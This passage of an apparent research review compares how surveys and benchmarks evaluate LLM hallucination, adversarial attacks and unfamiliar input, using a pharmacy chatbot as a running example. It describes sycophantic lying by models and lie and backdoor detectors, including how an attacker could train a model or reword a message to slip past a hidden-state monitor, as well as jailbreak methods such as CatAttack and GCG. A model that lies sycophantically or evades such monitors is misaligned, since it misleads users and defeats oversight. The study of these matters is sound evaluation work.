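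The detector failed on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. Its AUROC there was about 0.55. It also failed when the prompt asked the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement broke the user's expectations. A classifier trained on those reversed cases scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it usually ranked them the wrong way round. In the pharmacy example, a detector trained on ordinary factual errors might miss the bot agreeing with a customer who says he is a doctor and believes that two hours is enough.

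Ying and colleagues trained one classifier on all the kinds together, and it did well on all of them. This is the best evidence that a single detector can cover varied failures, but the classifier had examples of every kind during training. The experiment also covered only truth and lying, so it doesn't show that a classifier could detect attacks and unfamiliar input as well. Neither LLMScan nor AbnorDetector was tested on a kind of failure left out of its training.

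An alternative is to train a detector only on normal behaviour and flag whatever departs from it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) explains that this approach makes no assumption about how the odd behaviour arises, whereas backdoor detectors usually look for a rare word or pattern in the input. LUNA's score for unfamiliar and adversarial input similarly needs no examples of either.

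So far, such detectors have done well mainly on easy cases. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), detectors based on hidden states had an AUROC above 0.94 for a backdoor with a simple trigger, once the model had learned it well. In a harder case, Mahalanobis distance did little better than guessing. An attacker who controls training can also penalise the model for any visible difference between its normal and triggered hidden states. The fake manager has no such control, but he can keep rewording his message until it gets past the detector. Zhou and colleagues expect it to be very hard to produce harmful output while keeping the hidden states normal, but they did not test AbnorDetector against an attacker who tried to do so.

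## Do surveys and benchmarks evaluate the three together or separately?

Most surveys and benchmarks cover the three concerns in one framework but test each with different questions. The results can show that a model hallucinates often and is easy to attack, but they seldom show whether the attacks cause the hallucinations. The frameworks also differ in which of the three they group together.

### Where surveys place the three

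*Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides trustworthiness into seven categories and 29 sub-categories. It puts hallucination under reliability, along with misinformation and sycophancy, and puts attacks and distribution shift under robustness. It also lists a mismatch between training and test data as a possible cause of hallucination, which links the two categories.

The robustness survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues has one branch for adversarial robustness and another for OOD robustness, which contains both OOD detection and hallucination. They associate hallucination mainly with changed knowledge and with inputs outside the training distribution. This fits an invented dose for Zelvoritan, but the scheme has no natural place for a wrong answer to an ordinary question about paracetamol. The adversarial branch also includes spelling mistakes and very long prompts, which users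 often produce without wanting the model to fail.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviews work up to June 2025 on models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. It puts hallucination under truthfulness and jailbreaks under safety. Its robustness chapter is mainly about adversarial changes to the input that lead to false answers, so much of it could also be classed as hallucination under attack. The hallucination chapter cites evidence that reasoning models often fail to decline unanswerable questions, and the robustness chapter reports the same weakness on altered maths problems.

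| Survey | False output | Attacks | Unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Yao and colleagues | Reliability | Robustness; resistance to misuse | Robustness |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | OOD robustness | Adversarial robustness | OOD robustness |
| Wang, Yu and colleagues | Truthfulness | Safety; robustness | No heading of its own |

The surveys also give different advice on evaluation. Liu, Yao and colleagues want more fine-grained tests, because they found that alignment (training a model to behave as people intend) improved some categories much more than others. Zhang, Wu and colleagues are more concerned with old test questions leaking into training data, and they want new datasets that models have not seen. They also propose a single objective for robustness, which in simplified form is

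loss on ordinary inputs + α · loss on altered inputs + β · difference between the two sets of answers

An evaluator can set α and β to suit the application. This puts everything on one scale, but the evaluator must first decide how much an inconsistent answer matters compared with a wrong one.

### Liu, Yao and colleagues' case for fine-grained tests

Liu, Yao and colleagues tested six models, from the original GPT-3 to GPT-4, on eight of their 29 sub-categories, but not on distribution shift.

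GPT-4 did best on the hallucination test, which had 300 multiple-choice items. Each item gave the model a short text, a question, one correct answer and one hallucinated answer.

In the robustness test, the researchers asked each model whether each of 1,000 sentences made sense, then asked again after GPT-4 had added typing errors. GPT-4 also judged whether the two answers agreed. Because models sometimes change their answers for no reason, the researchers asked about the clean sentence twice to get a baseline. Every model was much less consistent when the second version had errors, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were surprisingly vulnerable. The best model on the other test was therefore clearly weak on this one, which a single overall score could have hidden.

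But the robustness result has a serious confound. ChatGPT and GPT-4 mostly erred by answering "No" to the misspelt version, meaning that it did not make sense. One such sentence began "As a pearent, I usaully give my kids lunchh to takee to scchool". Many people would also say that this makes no sense, or at least hesitate. Because the question was about the sentence itself, adding misspellings may have changed the right answer. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that was confused by the misspellings from one that detected them. A question about the minimum wait between doses of "parcetamol" would be a fairer test, since the answer is four hours however the customer spells it.

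The test also measures consistency rather than truth, so a model that gives the same wrong answer twice passes. GPT-3 had the smallest fall in consistency, but only because its answers to clean sentences were already inconsistent. Liu, Yao and colleagues call the errors "typo attacks", but GPT-4 generated them by adding common misspellings, without checking which ones made a model fail. By the definitions used here, this is closer to a test of OOD robustness than of adversarial robustness.

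The hallucination test also has problems. One sample text introduces *House of Anubis*, a television series based on a Dutch-Belgian one, and continues "It first aired in September 2006". The question is when the Dutch-Belgian series first aired. In the answer key, 2006 is correct and "The year is not specified" is the hallucination. But "it" could refer to either series, so a model that chose the second answer may have read the text carefully rather than hallucinated.

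A comparison within the same study better supports separate tests, because the correct response in both tests was to decline. GPT-4 refused close to 100 per cent of unsafe requests but less than 60 per cent of questions that invited a gender stereotype.

### DecodingTrust and TrustLLM

*DecodingTrust* (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, including adversarial robustness, OOD robustness, toxicity, privacy and fairness. Hallucination was not one of the eight.

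In *TrustLLM*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024) added truthfulness and tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets. The table gives the range of scores on some of their robustness tests, with F1 again out of 100.

| Test | Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Share of prompts the model declined | 80.5% (GPT-4) | 0.4% (Baichuan-13b) |
| Recent product reviews | F1 | 96.6 (Llama2-13b) | 40.3 (Baichuan-13b) |
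| Recent medical cases | F1 | 89.5 (GPT-4) | 30.5 (Koala-13b) |
| Open-ended questions with noise added | Similarity of answers before and after | 97.64% | 88% |

On truthfulness, the models often failed when they had to rely on what they had learned in training, and did much better with outside sources. Most of them hallucinated less on multiple-choice questions than in open-ended tasks such as dialogue. This suggests that the 300-item test above was easier than answering the pharmacy's customers, because it gave the bot two answers to choose from.

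The OOD detection score is hard to interpret because it only counts how often a model declined. Llama2-7b declined 46.5 per cent of the OOD prompts, but it refused 57 per cent of harmless prompts in another of the benchmark's tests. The two tests used different prompts, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but there is little reason to think that Llama2-7b declined the OOD prompts because they were unfamiliar. A proper test would also include similar questions on familiar subjects, as Bang and colleagues did when they asked about real medicines alongside made-up ones.

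TrustLLM's scores on reviews and medical cases depend heavily on the set-up. Wang, Hu and colleagues had tested ChatGPT on the same two datasets a year earlier. ChatGPT's F1 on the medical cases was 20.2 in their study and 83.0 in TrustLLM, and its F1 on the reviews was 60.6 in their study and 90.3 in TrustLLM. ChatGPT is unlikely to have become so much better at diagnosis. The model version may have changed, and Huang, Sun and colleagues had people read the diagnoses that their keyword search could not match. Their prompt for the reviews also included the customer's star rating, which nearly gives away whether a review is positive.

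Small differences between models are even less informative. Huang, Sun and colleagues note that Llama2-13b beat the larger Llama2-70b on both datasets, and suggest that large models may overfit. But the gap was 0.1 points on the 400 reviews, which is less than one review, and 2.1 points on the 100 medical cases, which is about two cases.

### Successors in 2025 and 2026

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*, introduced TrustGen, which shares its lead author with TrustLLM. The main change from TrustLLM is that software keeps producing new test items. One module collects material, for example by browsing the web, another turns it into test cases, and a third varies the wording. This addresses Zhang, Wu and colleagues' concern about leaked questions. TrustGen puts hallucination under truthfulness and jailbreaks under safety, and scores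 robustness separately. It has no separate heading for OOD detection, which TrustLLM measured.

*Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) presents MultiTrust-X, which tests 30 models that take images as well as text on 32 tasks. It comes closer to covering all three concerns because it tests truthfulness and divides robustness into an OOD part and an adversarial part. The models' performance varied little across the OOD settings, which included artistic pictures and images from special sensors. But most models became much worse at describing pictures that attackers had altered, and accuracy sometimes fell from above 90 per cent to below 20.

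Smaller studies tend to select from existing benchmarks. *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* (2025) scores adversarial robustness, OOD robustness, fairness and machine ethics, but not truthfulness. Its tests include AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026) lists TruthfulQA for factual errors, HarmBench for attacks and a third benchmark for bias. TruthfulQA and AdvGLUE both date from 2021, so developers have had five years to train on their questions, deliberately or not. The 2026 system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic use newer tests but also cover attacks and hallucination in separate sections.

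The large benchmarks test the three on the same models but rarely on the same questions, which limits what we can learn about how the three are related. Suppose the pharmacy's bot gives false answers to 10 of 100 questions in a hallucination test and fails on 10 of 100 in an attack test. If both tests use the same 100 questions, the pharmacy can see whether the bot fails on the same 10 or on 20 different ones. If it fails on the same 10, it may know too little about a few drugs, and better leaflets could fix both problems. If the tests use unrelated questions, the pharmacy learns the two failure rates but can't tell whether the failures overlap.

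### Do the scores move together?

Scores for whole models can still show whether models that do well on one concern tend to do well on another. Huang, Gao and colleagues describe a "ripple effect" in trustworthiness, where a change in one dimension affects others. Their examples include models that become so cautious that they are less helpful.

They also published scores for 19 language models, which allow a rough check. Spearman's rank correlation measures whether two scores put the models in the same order:

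ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. The table ranks some of the models on truthfulness and robustness. Tied models share the average of their ranks, so the three tied for first on robustness each get a rank of 2.

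| Model | Truthfulness rank | Robustness rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Plus | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| o1-preview | 2 | 13 | 121 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 6 | 19 | 169 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 15 | 2 | 169 |
| Other 14 models | – | – | 622.5 |
| Total | – | – | 1,101.5 |

With 19 models, n(n² − 1) is 19 × 360, or 6,840, so the correlation is 1 − 6,609/6,840, or 0.03. The two rankings are practically unrelated. The same calculation gives 0.33 for truthfulness and safety, and 0.15 for safety and robustness.

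These figures are weak evidence of independence. With only 19 models, a measured correlation of 0.03 is consistent with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5. The scores are also close together (truthfulness ranges only from 58.5 to 68.2), so a little noise in the test could change much of the ranking. The published table may also contain errors, because 16 of the 19 models each have the same score for fairness as for privacy. That looks like a copying mistake, though it doesn't affect the columns used here.

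TrustLLM's results allow a similar check within a single concern, the handling of OOD inputs. Across its 16 models, the rank correlation between OOD detection and average F1 on the recent reviews and medical cases is 0.18, so the two are only weakly related in these results. Oasst-12b, for example, ranked third on the reviews and cases but fourteenth on detection. However, the detection score is a poor measure of detection.

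In MultiTrust-X's correlation analysis, truthfulness, avoiding toxic output and recognising private information were somewhat correlated, perhaps because each requires a model to interpret images accurately. Most other pairs of dimensions were only weakly correlated. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* concludes that evaluators should test each dimension independently.

### General capability as a common cause

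Two scores can also rise together simply because better models do better at most things. To measure this effect, Ren, Basart and colleagues (*Safetywashing*, 2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to reduce them to one number per model. This number accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models, so they treated it as a measure of general capability. They then arranged every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model, and calculated the rank correlation between each benchmark and the capability measure.

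| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| AdvGLUE | Altered text | 0.66 |
| AdvGLUE++ | Altered text, stronger attacks | 0.46 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Harmful requests | −0.31 |
| TAP | Jailbreaks written by another model | −0.43 |
| GCG | Jailbreaks with computed gibberish | −0.28 |

For comparison, the average correlation between two ordinary capability tests was 0.68. By that standard, TruthfulQA measured capability as well as the capability tests did. In the paper, "safetywashing" means presenting this kind of general improvement as progress on safety.

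A common cause like this can create a correlation between two otherwise unrelated tests. If capability is the only link between them, their correlation should be roughly the product of their correlations with capability. For TruthfulQA and AdvGLUE that is 0.81 × 0.66, or about 0.53. A correlation of that size could therefore arise just because capable models do well on both tests, and wouldn't be evidence that truthfulness itself helps models resist attacks.

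The usual correction is a partial correlation, which estimates how closely tests A and B are related among models of equal capability, C:

r(A, B given C) = [r(A, B) − r(A, C) · r(B, C)] / √[(1 − r(A, C)²)(1 − r(B, C)²)]

An observed correlation of 0.53 would become zero, and one of 0.70 would become about 0.38. (These two are made-up values, since Ren, Basart and colleagues report each benchmark's correlation with capability and not with the other benchmarks.)

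The same reasoning predicts the opposite for jailbreaks. The product for TruthfulQA and TAP is 0.81 × −0.43, or about −0.35, so more truthful models would tend to be easier to jailbreak even if truthfulness itself were not the cause. This reasoning does not apply to the conflict between truthfulness and refusal that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because they changed a single model rather than comparing models of different ability.

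Weak models may resist jailbreaks partly because they can't follow the prompts. Liu, Yao and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked models for negative stories about celebrities and help with cyberattacks. The original GPT-3 scored better than a version trained to follow instructions because it replied with unrelated nonsense, which the judge counted as a refusal.

"Adversarial robustness" therefore covers tests that behave very differently. Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on the ordinary GLUE tasks that AdvGLUE alters correlated with capability at 0.62, about the same as scores on the altered versions. So a model's AdvGLUE score mostly reflects how well it does the underlying tasks. The drop in score from the ordinary version to the altered one would measure robustness better.

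The contrast is sharper in image classifiers. Accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that are hard for classifiers, had a correlation of 0.98 with ordinary accuracy, while accuracy under a standard attack that makes small computed changes to images had a correlation of −0.42. If difficult natural text behaves like difficult photographs, OOD robustness should improve as models improve, but resistance to adversarial attacks may not.

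The study did not cover OOD detection because it excluded anomaly detection, which lacked well-established benchmarks. According to the study, researchers commonly hold the model constant when they compare OOD detection methods. This removes the effect of model capability, as long as later researchers keep doing it.

The choice of measure also matters. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right about 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident, which is useful for deciding when to abstain. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, because it rewards accuracy as well as calibration. A developer could therefore improve it just by training a larger model. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy.

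Ren, Basart and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability and, where possible, measure something that does not simply rise with it. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the negative correlations they found for jailbreaks may not hold today. Developers have since worked hard to train models against such attacks, and GPT-6 Astra was both more factual and harder to attack than GPT-5.6 Sol.

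Other work also links trustworthiness to capability. TrustLLM's rankings often resembled those on general leaderboards. In MultiTrust-X, the correlation between general ability and overall trustworthiness was 0.69, so differences in ability account for about half of the variation in trustworthiness between models (0.69² ≈ 0.48).

### Refusals

How often a model refuses can also affect several scores at once. Most of the tests in *Enhancing Trustworthiness with Mixed Precision* count a refusal as an error, so the study reports a refusal rate next to each trustworthiness score. Other tests count a refusal as a success.

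Suppose a developer changes a bot so that it declines one message in five at random. Its accuracy on AdvGLUE falls by a fifth. Its attack success rate also falls by a fifth, as does its hallucination rate if the test counts false statements over all questions. Its OOD detection score in TrustLLM rises, for instance from 40 per cent to 52. Someone comparing the scores before and after might conclude that the bot's adversarial robustness on text had worsened and everything else had improved, although the bot is no better at recognising attacks, unfamiliar questions or its own mistakes.

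### Tests that combine two of the concerns

Some tests combine the concerns, though papers usually report the result under only one. TrustLLM has a truthfulness test in which the user's message contains a factual error and the model should point it out. For example, a customer might ask the pharmacy bot, "Since the wait is two hours, can I take the next dose at three?" The bot should correct the error whether the customer is honestly mistaken or trying to trick it. Models that were generally less inclined to agree with users did better on this test.

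MultiTrust-X includes several such combinations. It tests truthfulness with misleading prompts and optical illusions. Its robustness tests include attacks that alter a picture so that the model gives a description the attacker chose. These attacks worked more than half the time on several models, including the commercial Qwen-VL-Plus. Every success is also a hallucination as defined here, because the picture does not support the description, but *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* counts it only towards robustness. Similarly, a wrong description of an artistic picture is a hallucination on unfamiliar input, but it lowers the OOD score and not the truthfulness score.

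Wang, Yu and colleagues describe similar tests for reasoning models. An attack called CatAttack adds irrelevant text to a maths problem, such as the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, which can lead the model to a wrong answer. In another test, the researchers waited until a model had answered correctly and then expressed doubt, which caused an obvious drop in accuracy. The second test is especially useful because the model has already given the right answer, so a later wrong answer can't be due to missing knowledge.

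Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio used the same principle when they reworded questions that a model had answered faithfully from a document. Their test covers attacks and hallucination on the same items, but they meant the rewordings to stay natural, so it doesn't measure the effect of unfamiliar input. Yao, Ning and colleagues' test with gibberish prompts involves all three concerns but gives only one success rate. It has no matching set of unoptimised gibberish, so it can't show how many of the false answers came from the attacker's search and how many any gibberish would have produced.
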